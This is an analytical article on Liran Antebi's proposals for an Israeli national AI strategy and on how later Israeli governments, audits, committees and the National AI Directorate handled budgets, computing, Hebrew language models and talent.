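# Liran Antebi's Proposals for an Israeli National AI Strategy, and What Israel Has Done

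## Antebi, her study and the Israeli AI sector

Liran Antebi is an Israeli political scientist who studies military technology, mainly unmanned vehicles and artificial intelligence (AI). The Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a research institute in Tel Aviv, published her study *Artificial Intelligence and National Security in Israel* in Hebrew in September 2020 and in English in February 2021. In it, she argued that Israel was one of the leading countries in AI but could lose that position. She called for a national strategy, a body to run it, lasting investment and rules for the use of AI in defence. Israeli governments have since approved AI programmes in 2021, 2023 and 2026, which partly overlap with her proposals.

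### Career

According to *Liran Antebi*, a short profile by the Israeli news agency TPS, Antebi wrote her doctorate at Tel Aviv University on how military robots affect democracies' use of force in asymmetric conflicts, which are wars against much weaker and often non-state opponents. In 2013 she led an international project on unmanned vehicles. In 2023 she was director of the INSS programme on advanced technologies and had taught at Tel Aviv and Ben-Gurion universities, according to the author biographies in Inbar Dolinko and Antebi's *Embracing the Organized Mess* (2023), a study of Israeli defence AI. Dolinko was Antebi's research assistant on the memorandum.

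She also belonged to the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of experts that advised the United Nations on weapons able to attack without direct human input, and she has advised the Israeli Defence Ministry. In a CTech interview, *The problem is not with the weapon, it is with the AI*, she could not discuss the details of her work for the ministry, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its policy reflects her advice.

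Antebi now also has a commercial interest in the field. By September 2025 she was vice president of strategy at Shifters AI and a senior researcher at Tel Aviv University, according to *The IDF was among the first militaries in the world…*, CTech's report of a conference talk it dates to 8 September. StartupIM's company listing, *Shifters AI*, gives 2023 as the founding year and describes an unmanned ground vehicle still in development. Konfortes (2026), in the Hebrew trade press article *How Does AI Enable Autonomous Robots to Keep People out of Danger?*, describes the firm's product as teams of autonomous robots for dangerous tasks on the ground.

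The memorandum came out three years before the company existed, so her post there cannot have shaped it, but the post is relevant to what she has said since. In the 2025 talk she said ground robots were still rare on battlefields and that this was about to change. That forecast may well be right, but readers should know that it concerns her employer's market.

### How she made the memorandum, and what it covers

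In 2019 INSS convened a team of experts to work out an AI policy for Israel, according to INSS's page for the memorandum. Antebi drew on the team's discussions, as well as policy documents, academic research and interviews with professionals. The team helped her frame the study, list the challenges and plot the recommendations, though she takes sole responsibility for the text.

Antebi thanks twelve committee members by name. Four came from INSS, one of them an intern. Four more served in the army, the Intelligence Ministry, the Prime Minister's Office and MAFAT, the Defence Ministry's research and development directorate. The rest were a retired colonel, the research director of a university centre on technology and security, and two people from the AI business. The group was well suited to finding out what security agencies lack but weaker on research, since she lists nobody as a university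 scientist working on machine learning. That may be connected to her view that academic studies are often too theoretical for the security establishment's needs.

Antebi wrote the memorandum to explain AI to commanders, managers and politicians, and to recommend a policy. At least half of it is a primer on the technology, its military uses and other countries' policies. Her recommendations mostly concern what she calls the "hard" side of national security: armed forces, intelligence, weapons and the industry behind them. She lists jobs, inequality and disinformation among the challenges but says little about them in her proposals. She had in mind the AI of the 2010s, chiefly deep learning systems trained for one kind of task, such as recognising objects in images. She reported that experts disagreed about whether general AI, able to do a wide range of tasks at a human level, would arrive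 within two decades.

Antebi sorts her recommendations, 41 in all, into seven groups:

- On organisation, Israel should adopt a national strategy with a body to manage it, start a multi-year programme like the one it has for cyber security, and make the army and the ministries quicker to take up new technology.
- On research and development, the security establishment should do more research of its own, add AI to products in which Israel is already strong, such as drones, and develop both Hebrew language processing and ways to counter an enemy's AI.
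- On budgets and national infrastructure, the state should give the security agencies computing facilities and a continuing budget, and should decide which fields are too large for a country of Israel's size.
- On human resources, the agencies should manage their specialists jointly, with common roles and incentives to stay, and should teach non-technical commanders what AI can and cannot do.
- On ethics, law, standards and safety, Israel should write safety norms and an ethical code for defence AI, decide which systems must keep human supervision, and review its export rules.
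- On knowledge sharing, the agencies should set up permanent channels between them so that they stop duplicating one another's work.
- On international affairs, Israel should track the AI capabilities of other states and companies, do joint research with partners, and decide which uses of AI it wants treaties to limit.

Antebi calls national infrastructure and human resources the "burning issues". The national strategy and its managing body come first on her list, but she does not give them that label. A plausible reading is that the agencies were short of computers and skilled people at the time, and that she saw the managing body as the means of getting them, though she does not say so explicitly. She notes that some of the 41 items would need large budgets and others hardly any money, but she gives no sums or deadlines for any of them. This makes it hard to say what a government that accepted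 them would have had to give up.

### Who does what in Israeli AI

Antebi assumes in her proposals that the army matters to the Israeli AI sector as much for the people it trains as for the systems it buys. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) select talented school leavers for technology units such as Unit 8200, part of military intelligence, and LOTEM, which handles operational computing. Recruits get training and several years of experience, then go to university, join companies or found their own.

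MAFAT works with the defence industry, universities and civilian firms on research, and in 2023 it gained a directorate for emerging technologies, including AI. Its main civilian partner is the Israel Innovation Authority, the government agency that funds and advises on civilian technology. Dolinko and Antebi credit the two with shaping defence AI, which was not the responsibility of any single body as of May 2023. Universities supply graduates and research, and a 2018 survey found 273 researchers in Israeli institutions who specialised in AI and related fields. Companies are by far the largest group. In March 2023, Start-Up Nation Central counted 2,039 Israeli firms with AI as a core technology, out of 6,995 active start-ups in its database. Many foreign companies also run research centres in the country.

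Antebi compares two diagrams to show what is unusual about Israel. In the diagram for other countries, universities train workers for industry, industry makes technology for the military, and the military gives industry projects and budgets. The Israeli diagram has more links. Soldiers take what they learned in service to universities and companies, and the many who continue to do reserve duty bring civilian know-how back to the army every year. She calls this "double feeding". The security establishment also funds or joins academic projects directly.

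Four features, in her account, keep the parties close:

- Familiarity: people in the army, the universities and industry often know one another already, so a contact takes little time to make.
- Short distances: technology firms sit near the ministries and the military headquarters, whereas Silicon Valley is a continent away from Washington.
- Culture: she describes Israeli working life as informal and entrepreneurial, with direct access to senior people, and adds a "partnership of fate", the sense among engineers and academics that the country's security is their own concern.
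- Military service: conscription and the reserves move people, and what they know, between the army and civilian life throughout a career.

Most of this is description, and Antebi does not measure how much cooperation the four features produce. The comparison with the United States gives her account some support. Google ended its contract for Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to interpret drone video, after its employees protested, and Antebi thinks such objections are a less serious problem in Israel. The diagram of other countries is surely too simple, though, because closeness is an Israeli strength but not unique to Israel. She herself names DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as one of the world's leading developers of security AI, and she writes that government and business also cooperate widely in China, by quite different means.

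Israel's small size also has disadvantages, which Antebi sets out in her chapter on challenges. A small economy can spend less. Foreign technology companies bring work and investment, but they compete for the same limited pool of specialists. The informality between people does not extend to classified networks, where agencies withhold data and even algorithms from one another, sometimes within a single organisation. Dolinko and Antebi later called the whole arrangement an "organized mess" that had served Israel well but that they thought would serve it less well as competition grew.

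### The argument for urgency

Antebi argues that Israel should act soon to keep its relative advantage in AI. Other states are organising themselves and spending, and she warns that without orderly management and enough investment, Israel's advantage will shrink and the country could fall behind its friends and even its enemies. Acting early would give it a better chance of keeping its lead.

Antebi supports the claim that Israel has an advantage in AI mostly with commercial figures. The number of Israeli companies working with AI grew from 512 in 2014 to 1,150 in 2018, when they raised about $2.25 billion. These figures are signs of strength, but the company count includes firms that apply AI in fields where Israel was strong anyway, such as cyber security and autonomous vehicles. Antebi's concluding chapter opens with Israel's relative advantage in AI, but three chapters earlier she wrote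 that in AI "Israel does not seem to have any special advantages" and located the country's advantage in areas such as big data and hardware.

The research figures are weaker still. Antebi cites a 2018 ranking by number of AI publications in which Iran came ninth and Israel 46th out of 152 countries. A raw count favours large countries, but Israel's per-head ranking for 2013–2017 was also only 18th of 42, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Bolstering Artificial Intelligence*, and its output was growing more slowly than elsewhere. On the military side, Antebi pointed in her 2025 talk to the 2021 fighting in Gaza, when the IDF said it had produced 200 "quality targets" in 12 days, a job that had once taken a year. This is evidence of speed and of early use in the field, but it doesn't show whether the targets were the right ones. Overall, the evidence for an Israeli advantage is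 much stronger in applying AI, in business and in the army, than in AI research.

Antebi documents other states' efforts more fully than any other part of her argument. The US Defense Department set up a joint AI centre in 2018 and planned to spend $2 billion on AI projects by 2023. China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and some estimates put its future investment at $150 billion, with an unknown share from the state. Germany had set aside about €3 billion, and France had promised €1.5 billion up to 2022. The memorandum includes no budget for Iran, the rival that worries Israel most, only its publication ranking and a presidential speech calling for cooperation with other Muslim countries.

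Her further claim about the erosion of Israel's position is a matter of judgement. The trends she reports for Israeli companies and funding were all going up without a national plan. Her main support is an analogy: Israel invested nationally in other areas of computing and science and became a leader in them, and it manages cyber security through a central authority. The chapter on other countries contains evidence on both sides. Russia's Skolkovo technology park, planned as a copy of Silicon Valley, lost many of its investors because of corruption and too much state involvement, while the United States led the field largely through private companies that its military had trouble recruiting. Neither case refutes her, since Russia also spent very little, about $12.5 million in 2019. But they suggest that how a state manages AI matters at least as much as whether it manages AI at all.

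Later evidence is also mixed. Dolinko and Antebi wrote in 2023 that Israel's leadership had diminished, partly because it lacked a strategy, a budget and central management, and partly because the country is small. In the same study, they put Israel fifth on that year's Global AI Index, an international ranking. In April 2026, the Israel Innovation Authority also warned that the position of Israeli high-tech could erode without a strategy suited to the new era, in a draft for industry comment titled *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI*. Officials had come to share Antebi's worry, but they still described the erosion as a future risk nearly six years after her warning, which suggests that any decline had been slow.

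The claim that early action is worthwhile is also a judgement, and the security agencies took a different view. Antebi reports that they preferred to spend on subjects such as cyber security, partly because they expected to be able to rely on civilian AI later. Letting rich companies pay for development and then adapting the results is a defensible plan for a small country. Antebi accepts part of it, as she recommends building security applications on existing civilian AI. But she objects that civilian systems learn from civilian data and can fail on military problems, that off-the-shelf products do not fit intelligence work, and that agencies with secret material cannot simply use a commercial cloud.

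How much Israel would lose by waiting therefore depends on how much military AI it can buy and adapt instead of building. Antebi's technical evidence on this comes from systems trained for a single task, which often fail outside their training setting. General-purpose models may adapt more easily, which would weaken that part of her objection, though the problem of secret data on commercial machines would remain.

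## One strategy, one responsible body and a budget

Antebi wants a national AI strategy, a body to manage it, and a multi-year programme modelled on the cyber one. The programme would survey the whole field, lead national policy on allocating resources, and settle questions of research and staffing. Its managers would therefore have a real say over money as well as giving advice.

Antebi's budget proposals depend on this. She wants the state to identify and fund research that matters to national security and would not happen without public money. In fields too big for Israel alone, it should cooperate with companies at home and abroad. She expected an "AI authority", which officials were discussing at the time, to make these choices. She also asks for "goal-oriented" budgeting, designed with help from the security agencies that would use the results. She doesn't explain the model, but it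 presumably means paying for a result, such as a working system, and not just for an organisation's running costs.

Antebi does not say in her recommendations where the body should sit, whether it needs its own law, or what it could order a ministry to do. Much of the later argument in Israel has been about these points.

The comparison with cyber security also has limits. According to *Israel attempts to catch up in AI* (The Jerusalem Post, June 2026), private companies drove much of Israel's success in cyber security and the government followed. Large AI projects need heavy public investment, which Israeli governments are slow to start. If so, Israel has a stronger reason to run a state programme in AI than it had in cyber security, but less reason to expect the same success.

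### The case for the organized mess

In 2023 Dolinko and Antebi described how Israel had managed without such a programme. They traced this "organized mess" to an informal culture, a habit of letting the market push technology forward, and constant threats that called for quick, flexible responses. They gave this approach a good deal of credit. Army engineers had built a system that warned soldiers near Gaza of anti-tank missiles, and another that spotted suspicious movements in video from the Syrian border. In two intelligence projects, Stargate and Startrack, soldiers worked beside start-ups, defence companies and academics, so that the army quickly got tools made for its needs. About a hundred veterans of Unit 81, a technology unit in military intelligence, founded some fifty companies between 2003 and 2010.

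None of this needed a national AI strategy. Dolinko and Antebi concluded that Israel used defence AI successfully "in the absence of coherent management and explicit budget allocation". A defender of this approach could add that running many separate projects is a sensible hedge when the technology changes every year, because a central planner's wrong choice would affect everyone.

Dolinko and Antebi nevertheless wanted a national plan, a dedicated budget and central oversight, so that Israel would stop relying on its close-knit technology sector to make up for weak government. Their evidence for this part is weaker. They point to stronger competitors and a falling international rank, rather than to particular defence projects that failed because nobody coordinated them. They also show that the disorder partly resulted from political instability. Israel held five national elections between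 April 2019 and November 2022 and went three years without a state budget, so nobody could have funded a large plan then.

### Two plans in 2020 and a fifth of the money

Officials had started on a plan before Antebi published hers. In 2018 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had the National Security Council set up the National Initiative under Isaac Ben-Israel and Eviatar Matania, who had earlier drawn up Israel's cyber plan. Hundreds of experts volunteered for about two years, and the final report came out in September 2020, the same month as Antebi's Hebrew edition. The report recommended spending 10 billion new Israeli shekels (NIS), and its central proposal was close to Antebi's. Golstein-Galperin (2025), a lawyer, recounts in the Hebrew review *Implementing AI in the Israeli Public Service from a Comparative Perspective* that it called for a dedicated government body with powers across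 ministries and a large budget.

The State Comptroller of Israel, who audits the country's public bodies, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the National Security Council never brought the recommendations to the government and that no authorised government forum discussed them.

The second plan came from the TELEM forum, a voluntary arrangement through which the state's research funders pool their money. Its AI committee, headed by the former chief scientist Orna Berry, reported in December 2020. Accounts differ on how much money it asked for. Dolinko and Antebi wrote that TELEM wanted NIS 1 billion over five years. The Comptroller wrote that the NIS 1 billion governments later approved was about a fifth of what the committee had asked for. *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee*, an INSS paper by Sobelman and Genkin (2025), gives the request as NIS 5 billion.

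The higher number is almost certainly right. Sobelman and Genkin report that the committee expected computing alone to cost about NIS 2.2 billion, more than a NIS 1 billion plan could cover. Dolinko and Antebi probably mistook the approved sum for the requested one.

Governments approved that billion in two phases, which together made up the National AI Program. In August 2021 the government adopted Decision 212, with up to NIS 550 million for 2021–2023. Ministers put the innovation minister in charge of AI policy, chiefly for regulation, data, ethics, civilian cooperation abroad and the civilian public sector. They expressly left the Defence Ministry's powers unchanged, so the innovation minister had no authority over the field that concerned Antebi most. The members of TELEM remained responsible for the programme itself, each leading its own part.

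The second phase was Decision 173, the Government of Israel's *Reinforcement of the technological leadership of the State of Israel* (2023). Ministers allowed up to NIS 500 million for 2023–2026. The TELEM partners did not sign the agreement to carry out the phase until September 2024, when the Israel Innovation Authority (2024) announced that it would run until 2027.

### What the Comptroller found

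In the audit, published in November 2024, the Comptroller found that six years after Netanyahu's order, Israel had no long-term national AI strategy, and no government body had overall responsibility for writing one, pooling the budgets and supervising the work. The innovation minister had launched a national programme in 2022, but her ministry dropped it after the government changed. TELEM voluntarily ran what remained, without authority over its members' budgets.

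The agencies had also failed to spend what they were given. By the end of 2023, when the first phase was supposed to be complete, they had signed agreements for about NIS 220 million of the 550 million, or 40%, and tens of millions of that had yet to be carried out. For computing, the largest item, they had signed agreements for 11% of the budget.

The Comptroller also noted that Israel fell from fifth to ninth between 2019 and 2024 in the Global AI Index published by Tortoise Media, a British news company. In the index of government readiness published by Oxford Insights, a consultancy, Israel fell from 20th in 2020 to 30th in 2023. The Comptroller attributed the decline partly to the government's failure to approve and run a broad programme.

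The rankings are the weakest part of this case. The Tortoise index grew from 62 countries to 83 over the period, so new entrants may account for some of Israel's fall, and Sobelman and Genkin note that the index does not adjust for a country's size. They add that Israel's Oxford rank was stable until 2022 and rose sharply in 2024. That rise is also weak evidence, because the compilers had mistaken a paper on AI principles for an official national policy.

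The unspent money is much better evidence for Antebi. Israel had expert advice and an approved budget, but the agencies still could not turn them into computers and researchers, which looks like a failure of management. A sceptic could argue instead that a state that cannot spend NIS 550 million in three years may not be fit to run anything larger. Which reading is right depends on whether a single responsible body would have been quicker than TELEM, and Israel had not yet tried one. The Comptroller thought one would help, but did not ask for a new body. He recommended that the Innovation Ministry carry out the role it already had, with the prime minister overseeing it through the National Security Council.

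### The Nagel Committee's NIS 25 billion

Netanyahu's office wanted to be the body responsible for AI. It first proposed a small council with five posts and NIS 7 million for two years, according to CTech's *Prime Minister's Office seeks control over public sector AI*. In 2025 Netanyahu went further and asked a committee under Yaakov Nagel, a former head of the National Security Council, to draft a plan to speed up AI development and propose a new agency in the Prime Minister's Office, according to JNS's *Netanyahu launches national AI strategy committee*.

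The committee reported in August 2025 and recommended spending at least NIS 25 billion over five years, including NIS 18 billion for computing, energy and operations. Golstein-Galperin puts the total at about 0.25% of Israel's GDP each year.

The committee's members were mostly former army and intelligence officers, with two professors of computer science. Neither the ministries nor the technology industry had a seat. The Finance Ministry had done no work on where the money would come from, according to Globes' *Draft national AI plan calls for spending NIS 25b*. People familiar with the committee replied that its task was to think openly first and leave the orderly process for later. This meant that nobody had compared the proposed NIS 25 billion with other uses of public money.

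Sobelman and Genkin objected to the goals themselves, arguing that the committee had pursued status symbols. Three of its seven strategic goals and two of its seven measures of success concerned either Israel's place in the rankings or a giant state-owned supercomputer. They wrote that a government can rise in an index by publishing policy papers it never carries out, while opening up public data or finishing a useful project may not change the country's rank at all. Officials who are held accountable for the country's rank will therefore spend money on improving it.

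This is a strong objection to using rankings as targets, and it applies directly to Antebi's budgeting proposal, because tying money to a goal helps only if the goal is well chosen. It is weaker as a criticism of the whole report, since most of the committee's goals had nothing to do with prestige, and an earlier INSS paper by Sobelman and Genkin had itself recommended a supercomputer two-thirds the size. They also accept that the National AI Program had failed, and they want a national strategy that measures computing by the total available in the country, with universities and private companies running most of it.

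### Decision 3375 and the National AI Directorate

On 21 September 2025 the government adopted the committee's main organisational idea by creating the National AI Directorate in Decision 3375. Golstein-Galperin compared the decision with the committee's recommendations and found that ministers had postponed most of the expensive or difficult ones.

| | Nagel Committee | Decision 3375 |
|---|---|---|
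| Role | A small coordinating unit in the Prime Minister's Office | The same |
| Staff | 25–30 core employees on special pay of NIS 70,000–95,000 a month | 20 posts, with pay and hiring terms for the head to negotiate |
| Money | At least NIS 25 billion over five years | NIS 120 million for the unit in 2025–2026, and no sum for the national plan |
| Legal powers | A law to fix the unit's status and powers | The head considers whether a law is necessary |

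The NIS 120 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate in Xinhua's *Israel launches national AI council to boost innovation, security* (2025). It came largely from cuts across other ministries. The committee had warned against this method because it thought quick results would then be very hard to achieve. From 2027 the unit's own budget falls to NIS 15 million a year according to Golstein-Galperin, or NIS 13 million according to CTech's *Netanyahu's office takes direct control of Israel's AI policy*.

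The lack of a law may matter more in the long run. Golstein-Galperin gives the example of the National Economic Council, which the government set up by decision in 2006. The decision mentioned future legislation, but there is still no law governing the council.

She also asks whether the Prime Minister's Office is the right place, since it traditionally directs and supervises ministries and is less used to carrying out projects. Ministers partly addressed this concern by moving the National Digital Directorate, which builds government online services, into the same office. The directorate was to serve as the "executive arm" for AI in public services, according to Port2Port's *National AI Hub Launched by Israeli Government* (2025).

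In October 2025 the Prime Minister's Office appointed Erez Askal, a reserve brigadier general who had commanded the army's visual intelligence unit, to head the directorate, without holding a competition. The Civil Service Commission allowed this for the first appointment only, citing urgency and the post's classification as a security position. CTech wrote that Askal might well be the best candidate but that a proper process would have taken only a few weeks. It also quoted officials who suspected that the move from the Innovation Ministry was partly about control of a growing budget.

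### The 2026 national plan and its money

Ministers had promised to approve a multi-year plan within 120 days of Decision 3375, or by January 2026. In May they approved a preliminary work plan covering academic staff, processors for universities and the public sector, and centres for developing applications, according to JNS's *Israel launches AI strategy centered on talent, computing power and fast-track incubators*. They approved the full plan on 16 June, as Decision 4255. It aims to make Israel one of the world's leading AI countries, according to Israel National News' *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (2026). Netanyahu launched the plan at a ceremony in August.

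Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* counts the plan as the fourth national AI plan in seven years and criticises it as a collection of loosely connected projects, from school lessons to a tender for a quantum computer, with no itemised budget. A senior industry source called it "too little and too late". Many of the critics in the article are anonymous, and some may stand to gain from larger public spending. But the plan does lack an itemised budget, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to tie money to goals.

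The directorate's modest approach is reasonable, given that an audit found the agencies had failed to spend most of a much smaller budget. The same industry source acknowledged that the task was huge and that the directorate was starting small to avoid being overwhelmed. The Jerusalem Post described the directorate's intended role as a coordinator and a "plumber" that clears red tape for private projects instead of building everything itself.

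The directorate's total budget is hard to determine because the reported figures do not fully agree. Globes put its 2026 budget at NIS 3 billion. It also reported that the government had moved NIS 1.1 billion into the directorate's budget after first approving it for the universities' budget committee, so not all of the money is new. The directorate had expected another NIS 2.5 billion for processors, but the Finance Ministry told it that its budget would grow by only NIS 1 billion. For individual projects, the directorate has spoken only of "dozens" or "hundreds" of millions. Only the NIS 120 million for the unit itself has clear public terms.

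If the NIS 3 billion is real, it would be three times what governments approved for the whole National AI Program, and more than half of the NIS 5 billion a year that Nagel wanted. "Modest" would then describe the list of projects better than the budget. But Israeli agencies have a poor record of spending approved AI money, and nobody has yet published what the directorate has spent.

The plan's future also depends on the 2026 election. Netanyahu launched it during the campaign, and Globes reported that the directorate might not survive in the same form under the next government. The risk is real, given what happened to earlier plans. The National Initiative was shelved partly because of repeated elections, the Innovation Ministry abandoned its 2022 programme after a change of government, and Decision 3375 reversed the 2021 choice of lead ministry. A directorate without its own law is easy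 to reorganise, and spending promised for later years still needs approval in each annual budget.

The directorate was still starting projects in November 2026. It opened an institute to work on nine national challenges, including health care and education, and aimed to carry out five missions within a year, according to i24NEWS's *Israel's AI chief* (2026).

### Is this the body Antebi asked for?

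Israel has followed Antebi's proposal in outline, as it now has a national body with a multi-year plan. The body's small size is consistent with her proposals, because she did not specify a staff size or a budget. A staff of twenty could manage a national strategy if ministries had to follow its spending decisions.

The evidence so far suggests that responsibility is still divided among government bodies. Globes reported that the government had put the Israel Innovation Authority in charge of quantum computing, yet the directorate published its own tender for a quantum computer while the authority was seeking bids for another. Officials in the Finance Ministry's budget department complained that the directorate and TELEM were both responsible for buying processors. When the electricity regulator stopped approving connections for new data centres for four months, the directorate could only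 join the discussion. The Israel Innovation Authority also published its own draft strategy for the high-tech industry in April 2026, a month before the directorate's work plan.

These disputes are at an early stage, and some overlap is normal when a new agency starts work in an area where many others are already active. Still, Antebi wanted the national programme to lead the allocation of resources, and so far the Finance Ministry appears to have more influence over that than the directorate. The new institute, which has missions and a deadline, comes closer to the goal-oriented budgeting she proposed, although its budget is only in the tens of millions of shekels.

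The difference is greatest in defence, Antebi's main concern. The directorate has announced mostly civilian projects, while MAFAT has its own AI directorate.

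## Computing, language technology, talent and defence–civilian cooperation

Most of Antebi's practical proposals address shortages inside the security agencies, which needed computing power, data they could use and share, better software for processing Hebrew, and specialists who would not leave for civilian industry. Israel has worked on these problems since 2021, but nearly everything the government has published about this work concerns the civilian side. The Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that defence bodies prepare for AI separately.

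### Computers and data

Antebi wants the state to pay for the security agencies' hardware, cloud services and internet connections because the agencies, unlike start-ups, are not allowed to rent from commercial providers.

Project Nimbus, Israel's biggest cloud project, only partly meets this need. Through it, Amazon and Google supply cloud services to the government, including the army. Most ministries are due to move their computing to Nimbus, which also gives officials access to the companies' AI tools. But Nimbus is a commercial service, and the army has been building its own private cloud since 2018. Defence budgets are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies now have the computing budget Antebi wanted.

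The national supercomputer is for companies and universities. In May 2025 the Israel Innovation Authority chose Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, to build it for more than half a billion shekels, according to the authority's *Nebius selected to establish Israel's national supercomputer* (2025). The authority began handing out discount vouchers in early 2026. It announced that they cover 1,000 of the roughly 4,000 processors, with 70% of that share for companies training models and 30% for research groups. Nebius can rent out the rest at market prices. A working machine is an achievement after years of unspent budgets, but an agency with secret data benefits only indirectly, through the start-ups that use it.

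Other projects are much larger, and mostly still on paper:

| Project | Processors | Who pays | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National supercomputer | About 4,000 | Mostly private, with NIS 150 million from the state | In use |
| Nagel Committee's supercomputer | About 60,000 | The state | Proposal from 2025 |
| 2026 national plan | Up to 100,000 | Cost not disclosed | Target |
| Data centres of four Nvidia partners | Over 200,000 by 2030 | Private companies | Announced in November 2026; Nebius has begun installing |

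Reports differ on how firm the government's processor target is. In June 2026 The Jerusalem Post described the cabinet decision as a commitment to about 100,000 processors. Two months later, in the same newspaper, the journalist Assaf Gilead called it a statement of intentions in *From supercomputers to quantum tech, Israel's AI strategy remains fragmented*. In November Askal still listed the processors among his targets, along with 2 gigawatts of energy infrastructure, according to i24NEWS.

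Private companies may build large-scale computing capacity before the state does. SDS AI, one of Nvidia's partners, plans to install 100,000 processors by 2029 and expects foreign AI companies to train models on them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Nvidia 'AI factory' announced in Israel with 200,000 AI GPUs*. If the private companies carry out their plans, Israel will have plenty of processors, and the state's main reason to buy more will be to have control over them. All of the projects need land and electricity, and approvals for data centres have taken years in Israel, compared with months in Texas.

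Antebi also wants a data strategy that gives security agencies better access to data while protecting it. The nearest civilian equivalent is the "virtual research room", an isolated space in the cloud. Officials approve a study, remove identifying details and load the data. The researcher works inside the room and takes out only results that officials have checked. The room is then deleted. About twenty Israeli health organisations already use this system, and in 2025 the National Digital Agency planned to offer it to all ministries on Nimbus.

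### Hebrew language processing

Israeli defence AI developed around sensors, and Antebi suggests that defence agencies also work on problems with other kinds of data, especially in intelligence. She recommends developing Hebrew text analysis, speech-to-text and text-to-speech because the security establishment works in Hebrew and the work would help local industry.

The Israel Innovation Authority adds an economic reason. It estimated that developing good language technology would take at least tens of millions of dollars to start, which a private company could justify only for a language with hundreds of millions of speakers, far more than Hebrew has. This argument was stronger when software had to be built separately for each language. Foreign companies now offer general models that handle Hebrew along with other languages, and Israel's courts have bought one.

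By 2023, MAFAT, the Israel Innovation Authority and the Innovation Ministry had set up a national language-processing plan. Its main product was to be a Hebrew and Arabic model with about 7 billion parameters. In April 2026 the authority reported that the programme had released large language models in both languages, transcription models and tools for common tasks, all as open source, but it gave no test results. Even so, Israel has probably carried out Antebi's proposal on language technology more fully than any of her others. Because the models are open source, agencies can copy them onto closed networks without asking permission.

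### Specialists, commanders and shared knowledge

Antebi wants the security organisations to manage their specialists jointly, training people to common standards and letting them move between organisations. Each organisation would have a post such as "head of data science", and the people in these posts would meet in a permanent forum. Less senior specialists would have their own channels, modelled on those in civilian industry.

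The government has mostly tried to increase the supply of specialists. When it announced the second phase of the National AI Program, the Israel Innovation Authority (2024) promised army training for hundreds of AI experts. The training programme has since started and is due to take about 100 people a year, who study for advanced degrees during their service and then join technology units. That is a large number for Israel, where only 300 to 400 people with relevant advanced degrees enter research jobs in high-tech each year. But the authority also expects the graduates to work in industry after their discharge. The published programme does not include the measures Antebi proposed for keeping people, such as better pay and transfers between agencies.

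Universities, working with Askal, planned to open a new AI degree in October 2026. The degree will take years to produce experienced researchers, and the number of academics who can teach the subject has stagnated. The directorate also wants to bring 100 scientists back to Israel, and by August three had agreed to come.

By 2021 the army was running an AI course with Microsoft. Any soldier could watch the general lectures on a phone, and there was a classified part on operational uses for majors and above. The course closely matches Antebi's proposal for teaching non-technical commanders, but it began so soon after her study that the study may not have inspired it.

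Defence–civilian cooperation has gone furthest in robotics. MAFAT's AI and Autonomy administration works with the army to bring products from start-ups, defence companies and research institutes into use. The administration's head, Yaron Sarig, said in the Israel Ministry of Defense's *This is the First Robotics War* (2025) that Israel had deployed tens of thousands of autonomous systems. Antebi recommends this military use of civilian technology. The deployment is weaker evidence about AI, because Sarig did not say how many of the systems used it and described robotics as "a critical bridge to the world of AI".

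Getting a company's product into the army is also easier than getting two secret agencies to share what they are working on. The institute that the directorate launched in November 2026 is meant to solve civilian coordination problems. Its staff will choose 10 to 14 missions a year and work out whether the main obstacle in each is regulation, data, technology or procedure. Askal's examples were fourth-grade mathematics, traffic on Highway 6 and a patient's first meeting with a doctor. The security agencies could use the same method on their own duplicated projects.

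### An agency that needs a Hebrew model

Antebi recommends using AI to search and summarise old and new intelligence material. An intelligence agency that wanted to do this with years of Hebrew reports and recorded conversations could start with one of the free Hebrew models, but it would run into difficulties at each later step.

1. Data: the free model learned from public text, so it will probably misread military abbreviations, code words and slang. The agency has to clean and label its own archive to teach it these, and it cannot see other agencies' archives. A civilian-style research room would not help much, because officials remove the names and an intelligence analyst usually needs them.
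2. Computing: the agency cannot send a secret archive to the national supercomputer, so it needs its own processors. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. For 7 billion parameters and 50 billion Hebrew words, or perhaps 125 billion tokens, that makes about 5 × 10²¹ calculations. Sixteen of the supercomputer's B200 processors could do this in roughly a week. Running the model every day for all the analysts would cost more over time, which is a good reason for Antebi's continuing budget.
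3. Staff: the agency needs engineers with security clearance, and analysts to check the model's answers. The army's new programme trains engineers for army units. The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, would get them only if people could transfer between organisations.
4. Permission to share: if the model works, a second agency will want it. The first may refuse, because an outsider can sometimes recover training data from a model, and Israeli agencies already withhold algorithms and results for fear of this. The second agency then has to start again. A forum of data-science heads could at least pass on the cleaning software and the tests.

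A bigger national supercomputer would solve none of these problems. An agency could make a useful start with a few processors of its own if it had the staff and clean data.

### Owning or renting the technology

Sobelman and Genkin, who criticised the Nagel Committee's supercomputer, are much more sympathetic to a national language model in INSS's *Does Israel Need a National Language Model?* (October 2025). Models reflect the texts and instructions their developers choose, and most easily available text is in English, so foreign models tend to present an English-speaking view of the world. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, either follows the Chinese government's line on the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre or declines to discuss it.

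Israel's courts adapted Google's Gemini model into an assistant for about 900 judges, registrars and their staff. Sobelman and Genkin also warn that citizens' data may have to leave the country, and estimate that processing costs at least 25% more than it could with a dedicated national model.

The worry about data is the better argument, although a national model may not be needed to address it. The two researchers cite a Google Cloud package called "Israel Data Boundary", which suggests that a customer can pay to keep data in the country. The cultural argument is harder to turn into policy, because someone in government would have to decide what the national narrative is. In intelligence work, a model that favoured Israel's account of events could do harm, since analysts need to understand how their enemies see things.

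The price depends on how Israel gets the model. The INSS paper includes estimates of $6–9 billion for developing Grok 4, a leading American model, which is about as much as the Nagel Committee wanted to spend on its whole five-year plan. There may also not be enough Hebrew text to train a large model from scratch. Training an open model further in Hebrew is much cheaper. The developers of DictaLM 2.0 did this with about 50 billion Hebrew words and got better results than much larger models. The owner can run such a model on its own computers, so this method would give Israel most of the control that Sobelman and Genkin want at a small fraction of the cost, as long as foreign developers keep publishing good open models.

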